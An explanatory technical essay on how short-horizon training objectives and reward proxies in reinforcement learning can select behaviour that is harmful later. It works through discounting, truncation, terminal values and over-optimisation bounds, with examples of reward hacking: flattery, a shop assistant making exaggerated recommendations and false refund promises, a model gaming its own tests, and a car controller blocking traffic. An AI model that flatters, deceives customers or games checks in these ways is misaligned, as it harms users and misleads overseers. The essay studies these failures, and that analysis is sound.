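# Can a short-horizon training objective look correct and still select behaviour that is harmful later?

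## What it means for a training objective to be too short

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes so as to score higher the next time. Developers must decide how long to keep scoring the results of an action. A game of chess ends by itself, but the consequences of advice or software continue for months or years, and developers usually stop scoring long before that. An objective with such an early cut-off has a short horizon. Short horizons are popular because programs learn more easily from results that come quickly, and on many tasks they do no damage. However, a behaviour can score well up to the cut-off and then do harm without lowering its score.

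### The basic terms

Suppose a shop puts a chat assistant on its website. A customer describes the television they want, the assistant recommends one, and at the end of the chat the customer rates the service from one to five. The television arrives a week later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models in a simulated shop similar to this one.

The agent is the program that learns, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is a large neural network, which training adjusts. The reward is the number the agent receives, here the customer's rating. An episode is one run through the task, from the customer's first message to the rating. Everything then resets for the next customer. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest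 average return.

Many training set-ups shrink later rewards before adding them up. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual rule of thumb that the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 amounts to looking two seconds ahead, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Rewards beyond this horizon still count, but their weight gradually decreases. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight falls on rewards 100 or more steps away, but a reward 500 steps away counts for less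 than one per cent of its size.

Changing only the discount factor γ can change what an agent does. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of two paths gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 1. The agent avoids this path when γ is very small or very large. At intermediate values, the agent is moderately short-sighted. It gives the gain more weight than the loss that follows, so it takes the path.

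Other set-ups count every reward for a fixed number of steps, H, and none after that. Those H steps are the window, and all value or harm that comes later is the tail.

Chat assistants mostly learn from ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. People compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training pushes the assistant towards replies with a high predicted score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this simplifies the general reinforcement learning setup. One prompt and one reply make up a whole episode, the reply gets a single reward, and the discount factor γ is usually 1. A discount factor of 1 gives later rewards full weight, but the horizon is still very short because the episode ends with the reply. In the standard version, the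 next prompt comes from a fixed dataset whatever the assistant wrote, so even the user's next message falls outside the episode. Developers can treat a conversation of many turns as one longer episode, but anything that happens after the conversation still falls outside it.

A rating is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of what they want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the true aim. For example, engineers who want a recommender system to make users happier measure clicks and watch time instead. Where the proxy and the aim differ, an agent may learn behaviour that scores well on the proxy but does not serve the aim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define reward hacking as behaviour that earns high reward in a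 way the designers would not want if they understood it. Flattery is a familiar form of reward hacking in chat assistants, and was extreme in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Three horizons that come apart

"Short horizon" can refer to three different lengths of time. The optimisation horizon is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still be credited to that action in training. The evaluation horizon is how much of an action's consequences a judge has seen when scoring it. The goal horizon is how far into the future the trained agent's own goals extend.

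In the shop, the optimisation horizon and the evaluation horizon both end with the chat, but they can differ. If the shop waited two weeks before asking for the rating, the customer would have had the television for a week. The evaluation horizon would then be two weeks, while training would still credit one rating to one chat. Liang and colleagues do something similar when they show the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a score. Developers could just as easily do the reverse by treating a twenty-turn conversation as one episode and having a rater score each reply as soon as it appeared. Training would then optimise over twenty replies, using scores from a rater who had seen almost none of each reply's consequences.

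Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic training, which credits each action only with immediate or near-term reward, with a judge who scores the action by how useful it is likely to prove later. They require the judge not to use what actually happened afterwards. The judge's forecast may therefore reach far ahead while the evaluation horizon, in the sense of consequences seen, stays at zero. Whether training relies on forecasts or on observed consequences matters because an agent can influence a forecast. The customer who rates the chat before the television arrives is also forecasting, and most of the information behind that forecast came from the assistant.

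The goal horizon is the easiest to confuse with the others. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might behave well in training for ulterior reasons, gives the example of developers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could end up with the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes or over all time. If both goals lead to the same conduct within the ten minutes, they earn the same reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest that the goal without a time limit may be simpler for a network to represent, because "follow instructions" is a shorter rule than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". A ten-minute training window therefore doesn't guarantee a ten-minute goal, but whether a longer goal is likely has to be settled by evidence.

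*Scheming AIs* also warns against inferring the optimisation horizon from what developers call an "episode". They may use that word for one chess game or one chat because it is a natural unit, but the optimisation horizon is the period whose consequences actually alter the training updates. For example, the standard design of language models encourages them, in training, to do work at one word that helps with later words, even though next-word prediction looks like a task with a one-word window.

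### Two faults

An objective that goes wrong in the long run may have either of two faults, and from outside they look alike.

In a cut-off fault, every reward inside the window is correct, and the only mistake is leaving out what happens afterwards. Suppose the customer's rating measures how clearly and patiently the assistant dealt with them, and the shop values clarity and patience for their own sake. Then every rating is correct, but the objective leaves out the unsuitable television. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study this fault in agents that learn from recorded data, where developers often cut long records into short segments to make training more stable. One of their conditions for doing this safely is objective consistency, which requires the truncated returns to rank policies in the same order as the full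 returns. This is stricter than a developer needs, because it would be enough for the top policy in the short ranking to be near the top of the long one.

In a proxy fault, the reward inside the window is a stand-in for the aim and happens to agree with it on the behaviour seen so far. Suppose now that the shop takes the rating as a sign that the customer has chosen the right television. That is reasonable if the assistant is candid, but not if it exaggerates. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, such as the model before RLHF. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. For example, average speed is a good proxy for smooth traffic as long as people drive normally. But when Pan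 and colleagues trained a controller for self-driving cars on average speed, the larger networks learned to stop their own cars on the slip road, so that the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down to let them in. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average journey time.

One way to tell the faults apart is to imagine the same reward rule over a longer window. A cut-off fault disappears once the window covers the whole period that matters, though it need not shrink steadily as the window grows. In the example of the path that gains 50 and then loses it, looking one step further includes the gain but not yet the loss. A proxy fault remains however long the window is, because the rule is still adding up the wrong quantity. The shop's rating could have either fault, depending on what the shop takes it to measure.

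The literature does not always separate cut-off faults from bad proxies. Pan and colleagues sort bad proxies into those that weight the right concerns wrongly, those that measure a concern by the wrong quantity, and those that measure over too narrow a domain, such as too short a time. This makes a cut-off fault a kind of bad proxy. That is defensible, since a truncated sum does stand in for a full one, but it obscures the fact that inspecting every reward may not reveal a cut-off fault. The two faults also tend to occur together. *Position* (2026) argues that human well-being takes time to show and is hard to observe at scale, so developers of assistants train on proxies that are available immediately, such as engagement.

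### What "looks correct" can mean

Developers who report that a training reward looks correct may be relying on quite different observations. The weakest is that the reward rises during training, which shows little more than that the optimiser works. Lambert describes the typical curve of over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the quality of the replies, by an outside measure, peaks and then declines.

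A stronger observation is that the reward matches the intended reward on every step anyone has checked. Auditors might read a thousand chats and agree with every rating. If the rating is a proxy, that agreement may not last, because it covers only the behaviour of the policy that produced those chats. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data behind the reward. If the only fault is the cut-off, the auditors will never find an error however many steps they check inside the window, because the reward for those steps is correct.

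The trained policy may also pass held-out tests, which use new cases of the same length as the training episodes. Such tests guard against overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, in which the model improves on the chosen measure, even in new cases, but the measure itself is imperfect. A held-out test with a better measure can expose a proxy fault. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote both a program and some of the tests for it. Ordinary training raised the measured reward, but the programs scored poorly on independent, high-quality tests. However good its measure, though, a test that ends where the training window ends does not measure what happens afterwards.

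### The question in terms of window and tail

Let T be the length of the whole period the developers care about, and J(π) the total intended reward that a policy π earns on average over that period. Cutting the period at step H splits the total in two:

J(π) = J_H(π) + L_H(π)

Here J_H is the part inside the window and L_H is the tail. Short-horizon training raises J_H, or a proxy for it, and puts no direct pressure on L_H. A policy π beats another policy π′ inside the window and loses to it overall when

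L_H(π′) − L_H(π) > J_H(π) − J_H(π′) > 0,

in other words when its disadvantage in the tail is larger than its advantage in the window. Say a candid recommendation is worth 3 in the chat and costs nothing later, while a glowing one is worth 5 in the chat and loses 10 when the wrong television arrives. The glowing recommendation wins by 2 inside the window and loses by 8 over the whole period.

A policy that loses such a comparison is not necessarily harmful, because it can fall short of the best policy and still do good. The threshold that Laidlaw and colleagues use for reward hacking also works here, so the trained policy counts as harmful if its J(π) is lower than the base policy's.

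For a cut-off fault, the question is whether training that maximises J_H can settle on a policy that is harmful in this sense because of its tail, even though the reward rises, every reward inside the window equals the intended one, and all held-out tests of length H pass. The question is the same for a proxy fault, except that the rewards need to match the intended ones only on behaviour observed so far.

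## How leaving out later rewards changes which behaviour is best

Short-horizon training selects the policy that scores highest within the training window. Leaving out later rewards therefore does harm only if a different policy would have scored highest over the whole period.

### How much a cut-off can cost

Let π_H be the policy with the highest score inside the window and π* the policy with the highest total over the whole period. Splitting both totals into window and tail gives

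J(π*) − J(π_H) = [J_H(π*) − J_H(π_H)] + [L_H(π*) − L_H(π_H)].

The first bracket cannot be positive, because no policy earns more reward than π_H inside the window. The reward lost by training on the short objective is therefore at most the second bracket, the amount by which π* does better in the tail. If every policy earns the same reward in the tail, the cut-off loses nothing. For example, a chess program loses nothing by ignoring the next game, because its moves in the current game don't affect the next one.

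When two behaviours differ in their later rewards, a very small advantage within the window can reverse their ranking. In the shop example, fully effective training would have chosen the glowing recommendation even if it had scored 3.01 and the candid one 3. The choice would have been the same whether the wrong television later reduced the reward by 10 or 10,000, because the score leaves out later rewards.

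Nidadala and Guthi prove with a small example that the cost has no upper limit. At each of ten steps an agent chooses between a greedy action, which pays 1, and a patient action, which pays 0. Both actions move it one step along the same corridor, but the first greedy action also leaves a permanent mark on the agent's state. At step 11 an agent with the mark loses 50, and an agent without it loses nothing. The scores depend only on the number of greedy actions:

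| Greedy actions | Score in steps 1–10 | Score in steps 1–11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −49 |
| 5 | 5 | −45 |
| 10 | 10 | −40 |

The policy that is greedy throughout scores highest over a ten-step window, with 10, but scores −40 overall. The patient policy scores 0 on both measures and is the best overall. If the final loss is M instead of 50, the greedy policy still scores 10 in the window, but its overall score is M − 10 lower than the patient policy's, and M can be arbitrarily large. If M is below 10, the greedy policy is better overall, and the window leads to the right choice.

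The short objective is misleading only about whether to take the first greedy action. Once an agent has the mark, each further greedy action adds 1 to both scores. The two scores would therefore be perfectly correlated in a set of records where every agent had taken at least one greedy action.

Lengthening the window to eleven steps makes patience the best policy, but training that improves an agent gradually may still miss it. Suppose the agent takes the greedy action with probability p at every step. Its average total is then

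10p − 50(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰).

If p starts at one half, 99.9 per cent of episodes already include a greedy action and end in the loss. One more greedy action adds 1 and almost never causes a loss that wasn't already coming, so small improvements raise p towards 1, where the total is −40. Small improvements lower p towards 0, the patient policy, only if p starts below about 0.35. A correct objective is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the search can still miss the best policy.

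### Discounting and the size of a distant loss

Under discounting, by contrast, a large enough loss in the distant future can still change which action is best. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and a loss of 50 after 100 steps, so its discounted value is 1 − 50γ¹⁰⁰. At γ = 0.95 the discounted loss is 0.30, and the agent takes the action. At γ = 0.99 it is 18.3, and the agent refuses. The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.962, where 50γ¹⁰⁰ = 1.

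By the usual rule of thumb, an agent with γ = 0.962 looks about 26 steps ahead, but it still refuses a gain that leads to a loss fifty times as large 100 steps later. An agent that ignored all rewards after 26 steps would accept that later loss whatever its size. Even an agent with γ = 0.95 accepts a loss 100 steps away only if it is less than about 169 times the gain.

Developers can therefore make up for discounting by raising the penalty. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how far they must raise it. In their set-up an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Let H* be the longest possible delay between the moment harm becomes unavoidable and the harm itself. An unsafe action then earns at most the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps and −C from then on, while a safe one earns at least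 the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action always comes out ahead if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of 100 steps, the penalty C must exceed 1.7 at γ = 0.99 and 168 at γ = 0.95. Developers must also know the longest delay and know in advance which states to penalise.

The switch at 0.962 is one case of a general result. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recounts that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the discount factors between 0 and 1 divide into a finite number of intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The last interval extends to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls the threshold above which the optimal policies no longer change the "Blackwell discount factor", and proves that every such problem has one. A developer who knew the threshold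 could choose a γ above it, but the threshold depends on the problem. If the loss of 50 arrives after 1,000 steps instead of 100, the switch moves from 0.962 to 0.996. More generally, *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### Fixed and moving windows

Fixed and moving windows can lead to quite different behaviour. A fixed window ends at a set time, such as the end of an episode, while a moving window always covers the agent's next H steps.

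When only rewards within a fixed window count, an agent that knows the time has reason to behave worse as the end approaches. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* with a game called Last Moment. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. Once inside, it loses 1 at every step and can never leave. If the game stops after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump. They found the same pattern in a simulated hopping robot that earned reward for moving forward. When the robot could observe how much time remained, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the time limit. The dive gained a little distance, and the robot fell after scoring had stopped.

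A moving window of two or more steps prevents the jump in Last Moment. If the agent jumps now, the window includes at least one step in the trap, whereas it includes none if the agent waits until the window's last step to jump. So the agent waits. Because the window moves forward with each step, the agent faces the same comparison every time and never jumps.

In other tasks, such postponement leaves the agent with no reward at all. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while it waits. An agent with a two-step moving window always plans to collect at the next step, because the reward will be larger then. It makes the same plan again at every step, so it never collects. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 waits twice and takes 3/4. Lattimore and Hutter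 prove that if an agent weights future rewards only by how far away they are, discounting by a constant factor is the only scheme under which its plans never change over time. They also note that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom have this problem in practice, probably because few games have such a reward structure.

Moving the window forward helps with delayed harm only if the agent can still prevent or reduce the harm once the window includes it. In the example of the greedy and patient actions, a ten-step moving window covers steps 1 to 10 at the first step, so the agent takes the greedy action. At step 2 the window includes the loss at step 11, but the agent already has the mark, and switching to the patient action would not prevent the loss. It therefore stays greedy to the end and finishes on −40, just as with a fixed window. If the agent could also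 remove the mark at any step, through a third action with a reward of −3, the moving window would lead it to be greedy for nine steps, remove the mark at step 10 and finish on 6. With the fixed window it would never remove the mark, and would still finish on −40.

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if nothing has gone wrong yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. Their example is a car that has not hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop, even with immediate full braking. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a similar definition and distinguishes the states that are safe now from the smaller set in which some policy can keep the agent safe from then on. A reward that checks each moment separately is the same for a car that can still stop and one that can't.

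To prevent irreversible harm, a window must therefore reach from the action that makes the harm unavoidable to the harm itself. For a car, that is roughly the time it takes to stop. The method of Thomas and colleagues assumes that such delays are usually short. They tested it on simulated walking and running robots, where the violation was mostly falling over. Their algorithm reached competitive rewards with fewer violations than the alternatives, and looking ten steps ahead worked slightly better than looking five ahead. The assumption suits falling robots, but a customer may need a week to discover that a television is unsuitable, and a software error can stay hidden for much longer.

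*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that even a long look ahead may not be enough in traffic. A mildly assertive merge can avoid a collision and still set off a chain of braking further back. The paper argues that a driving system also needs to remember what its earlier actions led to, including near misses. This argument is mainly about prediction. If the reward counts only the car's own collisions, neither a better memory nor a longer window will teach the car to avoid causing the braking.

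### Adding a value for what the agent leaves behind

Instead of lengthening the window, developers can add a terminal value, an estimate of what the state at the end of the window is worth. An exact estimate fully corrects the error caused by leaving out later rewards.

Let V(s) be the highest average total of intended reward that any policy can still earn from state s between the end of the window and the end of the whole period. Define the repaired objective as the window score plus this value:

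K(π) = J_H(π) + E[V(s_H)],

where s_H is the state at the end of the window and E stands for the average. After the window closes no policy can earn more than V(s_H), so J(π) ≤ K(π) for every policy. Now take a policy that makes K as large as possible and then continues in the best possible way. It earns exactly V(s_H) after the window, so its total J equals its K, which is the largest K there is. No other policy can have a higher J, because its J cannot exceed its own K. Maximising the repaired objective therefore maximises the intended one.

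In the greedy and patient example, V after ten steps is −50 for an agent with the mark and 0 for one without. Ten greedy actions then score 10 − 50 = −40, and patience scores 0. The repair also works with a one-step window. After one greedy action, the agent can at best collect 9 more and lose 50, so V is −41 and the action scores 1 − 41 = −40. With an exact terminal value, the length of the window does not matter.

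The proof requires the state to record everything that affects later rewards. If the state omits the mark, V must be the same for greedy and patient agents, so no estimate of V can distinguish them. The proof also depends on what V assumes will happen next. If a customer with the wrong television will never return it, a V that assumes a prompt return is too high. Developers should instead use the value of what will really happen.

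Pardo and colleagues tested this kind of repair on the hopping robot. They trained it in episodes of only 200 steps, but whenever an episode ran out of time, they added the estimated value of the last state. The robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. These training episodes were shorter than the ones that had produced the dive, so short episodes alone did not cause it.

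A wrong terminal value can bring the fault back. If the estimate is off by at most ε in any state, the chosen policy can lose up to 2ε compared with the best one. This worst case occurs when the estimate is ε too high where the chosen policy ends up and ε too low where the best policy would have ended up. Whether an error does harm depends mostly on whether it changes which policy is chosen. In the greedy and patient example, any estimate below −10 for the marked state leads to patience, so an estimate of −11 is badly wrong but harmless. An estimate of −9 leaves the agent with 40 less total reward. Training also tends to favour policies that exploit harmful errors, because steering towards overrated states raises a policy's score.

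*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives the corresponding bound for an agent that plans H steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. With a discount factor γ, it loses at most

2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound on lost reward is 198 with a one-step window, about 19 with ten steps and 1.2 with a hundred, because a longer window relies less on the estimate. Leaving out the terminal value is the same as estimating it as zero everywhere. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that estimate can be wrong by 100, which raises the bound for a hundred-step window to 115. No policy can lose more than 100 in total, so this bound is uninformative. These are worst cases, but the paper's experiments show a milder version of the effect. A simulated humanoid that was lying on the floor and planning over a short window quickly sat up but did not find the longer series of movements needed to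 stand. With the same window and a learned terminal value, it stood up consistently.

All this assumes that the agent can predict the next H steps correctly. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the bound to agents with an imperfect model of their surroundings by adding a term for the model's errors over the window. Thomas and colleagues warn that these errors compound as the agent looks further ahead. A longer window therefore reduces the damage from a poor terminal value but increases the damage from a poor model.

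### Short-horizon bias in tuning neural networks

The clearest measurements of a cut-off fault come from programs that tune the training of other neural networks. A network learns through many small updates, and the learning rate sets the size of each one. Loss, a measure of the network's error, is the right quantity for judging a learning rate, but a full training run takes a lot of computation, so a tuning program usually measures the loss too early, after far fewer updates.

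Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed the problem in a simple mathematical model of training. Training in this model is like descending a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, while random noise knocks the traveller from side to side. Shorter steps reduce the bouncing between the sides, which lowers the loss at once, but they also slow progress along the floor, where most of the long-run improvement lies. A program that chooses step sizes by the loss after a single update therefore shortens the steps far too soon.

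In a version with 1,000 dimensions, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum over 250 updates. A schedule optimised for the final loss ended at 4.25, and the best constant settings ended at 42.19. A schedule that always minimised the loss one update ahead ended at 63.86, which was worse than not adapting the settings at all. The schedule optimised for the final loss kept the learning rate high for about 50 updates, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and only then lowered the learning rate.

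When they removed the noise, the one-step schedule matched the best one. They also proved that, for training without momentum, looking one step ahead is optimal if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. The bias arises only when training has both noise and uneven slopes, as most neural network training does.

Wu and colleagues found the same bias in real networks. On a standard task of recognising handwritten digits, they chose one learning-rate schedule by the loss after 100 updates and another by the loss after 20,000. When they trained the network for 20,000 updates, the first schedule left a training loss more than a thousand times as large as the second, although the gap in classification errors was smaller. Overall, tuning over around 100 updates, which is typical of work in the area, chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. In early trials,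 tuning programs that optimised poorly sometimes stopped by chance at settings that worked well. The researchers warned against relying on this, because a better optimiser would then produce worse networks.

Later work found much less bias for other settings. In *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training*, Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) tuned how far to rotate the images in a network's first stage of training, to prepare it for a second stage on rotated digits. Their method traced effects through only one update of the second stage and reached 87.6 per cent accuracy in about half an hour. Tracing effects through all 1,000 updates of both stages reached 88.0 per cent but took about 20 hours. The initial rotation gave 80.1 per cent. They suggest that the kind of setting explains the difference in bias. A learning rate mostly affects how quickly a network approaches its final state, and a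 short test favours whatever looks fastest at first. A rotation changes the final state, so its benefit can show early.

That explanation is plausible but does not cover every case. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports tests on settings that control weight updates, such as the learning rate, in training runs short enough to examine in full. Tuning over the whole run gave substantially better results than short-horizon tuning on some small datasets, but similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The paper speculates that every tuning method gets stuck at an equally mediocre solution on this harder task, whatever its horizon. Short-horizon bias can therefore be severe, but its size depends on the task and on what the program is choosing.

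### How the horizon changes risk-taking

A cut-off can also change how much risk an agent takes. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. The process stops when the budget reaches zero, so the agent can never lose more than it has left, although the person it acts for may have to bear any further loss.

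The paper's example is an assistant whose budget is a user's remaining patience. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied. It can also give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied. On average these choices are worth 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best.

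Now suppose the user has only 10 units of patience left and one exchange remains, so any loss larger than 10 counts as 10. The three choices become worth 1, 8 and 9, and the assistant gives the extreme answer, which now has the highest value even though its worst possible outcome is the worst of the three.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that when the budget is small, short horizons encourage risky actions and long horizons encourage caution. A 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation matters little when one exchange remains but a great deal when hundreds do, because it puts all of them at risk. In one of their computed cases, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward.

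Raising the penalty helps with discounting but not here, because a loss of 1,000 counts as 10, just as a loss of 100 does. In the example, the fix is to raise the reward for leaving the user neutral until asking for more detail becomes the better choice. The results assume a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds and plans perfectly, so they describe what the objective encourages rather than what a trained model will do.

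### The case for shortening the horizon

Developers have good reason to use short horizons, because agents often fail to learn from long ones. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested agents that learn from recorded data on four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps for each. Standard methods stopped improving far below full success however much data they had, and larger networks did not solve the problem.

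Park and colleagues trace much of this failure to the way such agents estimate long-term value. An agent usually estimates the value of one state from the next reward plus its own estimate for the following state. Each estimate contains some error, and the errors accumulate from one state to the next. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, where the agent had to learn a sequence of 256 to 4,096 correct actions. As the sequence grew, an agent that updated its estimates one step at a time got worse faster than one that used 64 steps at a time, and its errors were largest in the states furthest from the goal. On the robot tasks, using several steps at a time often improved results substantially. A new method that also divided each task into subgoals was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks.

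Park and colleagues shorten something different from Nidadala and Guthi, although their work looks like a direct reply to Nidadala and Guthi, who cite it as an example of the practice they criticise. The several-step update of Park and colleagues adds up n actual rewards and then adds the estimated value of the state reached. This shortens the chain of estimates but keeps later rewards in the objective. It also counts more actual rewards than the one-step update does before relying on an estimate. Nidadala and Guthi's greedy agent learns from truncated returns with no value added for the state at the cutoff. If the state records the mark, the method of Park and colleagues can learn from later data that marked states are worth −50 and pass that value back to earlier states.

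None of the techniques fully solved all four tasks. Park and colleagues also note that several-step updates assume the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible over short stretches.

Dropping the tail can also make learning more stable. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) found, in agents that tune their own learning, that short truncation lengths increase systematic error while long ones increase random error. Random error can make policies hard to compare. Suppose two policies differ by 2 in the window and have the same average tail, but chance events give each tail a standard deviation of 100. A developer comparing whole-period totals would need about 20,000 episodes of each policy before the difference was twice its standard error. Ignoring the tail would identify the better policy much sooner. But if the policy that did better in the window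 had an average tail more than 2 lower than the other's, ignoring the tail would select the wrong policy just as quickly.

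## Why a rising training reward does not reveal the error

When the window is short, developers can see the training reward rise and still miss an error, for two reasons. The records from inside the window may contain no trace of the later harm, so collecting more of them would not help. Or the reward may be a good guide to ordinary behaviour but a poor one to the unusual behaviour that training produces.

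### Policies that leave identical records

Nidadala and Guthi give a simple example of missing evidence. An agent chooses L or R at its first step and then moves along a chain of states with no further choices. Every reward is zero until the end of the chain, where an agent that chose L receives 1 and an agent that chose R receives nothing. The learning method works from segments of H steps that begin just after the choice and stop just before the final reward. These segments are the same whether the agent chose L or R, so a method that uses only these segments has no basis for favouring L, however many it is given.

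A developer who tries to work out the right reward function from such records faces the same tie. Suppose the shop is deciding between two accounts of what it values. Under R₁ only the chat matters, while R₂ also subtracts 10 if an unsuitable television arrives a week later. Both give every chat the same reward. By Bayes' rule,

P(R₁ | data) / P(R₂ | data) = [P(data | R₁) / P(data | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

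Both accounts predict the same data, so the first factor on the right is 1. The shop's relative confidence in the two accounts therefore does not change, even if R₁ fits a million ratings perfectly.

In another of their examples, L and R lead into two separate chains, so the state shows which was chosen. But the learning method describes each state by a few features, and matching states in the two chains have the same features, which is called aliasing. The environment contained the information needed to tell the chains apart, but the developers' processing removed it.

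To break the tie, the learner needs a record that connects the choice with its outcome. In the first example, one complete run for each choice is enough, because the outcomes involve no chance. Segments that include the final reward but not the choice would show that some runs earn 1 and others 0, but not why. Overlapping segments can be enough if the states carry a mark of the choice, because early segments then show which choice produces the mark and late ones show which reward follows it. Nidadala and Guthi present longer records and richer features as alternative remedies for aliasing. In their example, though, richer features would only show that there are two chains. The learner would still need a record that reaches the end to know which is better.

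For the shop, this means matching each returned television to the chat in which it was sold. If one sale in 100 goes wrong, the shop must follow about 300 sales to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if every policy that produces the same distribution of H-step segments as the best policy also has the same total value:

same segments as π* ⇒ J(π) = J(π*).

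Both examples fail this test, since a worthless policy produces the same segments as the best one. The greedy and patient policies of the last section, by contrast, produce different ten-step segments, so that example satisfies the definition as written, although Nidadala and Guthi list it as a violation. A developer can tell those two policies apart but cannot learn from the segments which one is better. H-sufficiency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for learning the best policy from short segments.

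### Why accuracy before training does not carry over

When a proxy is at fault, the records often contain some evidence of the error, but only in behaviour so rare that checks miss it. Suppose one chat in 10,000 includes a false promise of a full refund. The reward model, the network that predicts customers' ratings, scores those chats 5 points too high and all others correctly, so its average error is 0.0005 points. An auditor who reads 1,000 chats at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding no false promise. Training then teaches the assistant to make this false promise in every chat, and the average error rises to 5 points, although the reward model has not changed.

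The loss that matters here is regret, the difference in true value between the best available policy and the one that training chose. Let ε be the reward model's average error, ignoring sign, on the behaviour that developers checked. If a new policy makes no behaviour more than C times as common as it was, its average error is at most Cε. Suppose this holds for both the chosen policy and the best one. As with a wrong terminal value, the loss is then at most twice the error:

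regret ≤ 2Cε.

In the refund example, C = 10 would limit the regret to 0.01 points. With no limit on how far training can go, C is 10,000 and the bound is 10 points.

More data reduces ε but may not solve the problem. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a result that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 for rewards learned from comparisons. In the setting Zhu and colleagues studied, the standard estimate of the reward approaches the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward for behaviour that the data support poorly, succeeds if the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

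Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that starts from correlation instead of average error. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy's situations and actions have moved from the base policy's. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the trained policy always does something that the base policy did with frequency p, then χ² = 1/p − 1.

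With a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the formula guarantees a true improvement only while χ² is below about 21. If the policy now always behaves in one way, it must therefore have behaved that way in at least one case in 22 before. Raising the correlation to 0.99 extends this to about one case in 200. If the behaviour previously occurred in only one case in 1,000, a correlation of 0.9 still allows a true loss of 13 standard deviations, though the actual loss may be much smaller or zero.

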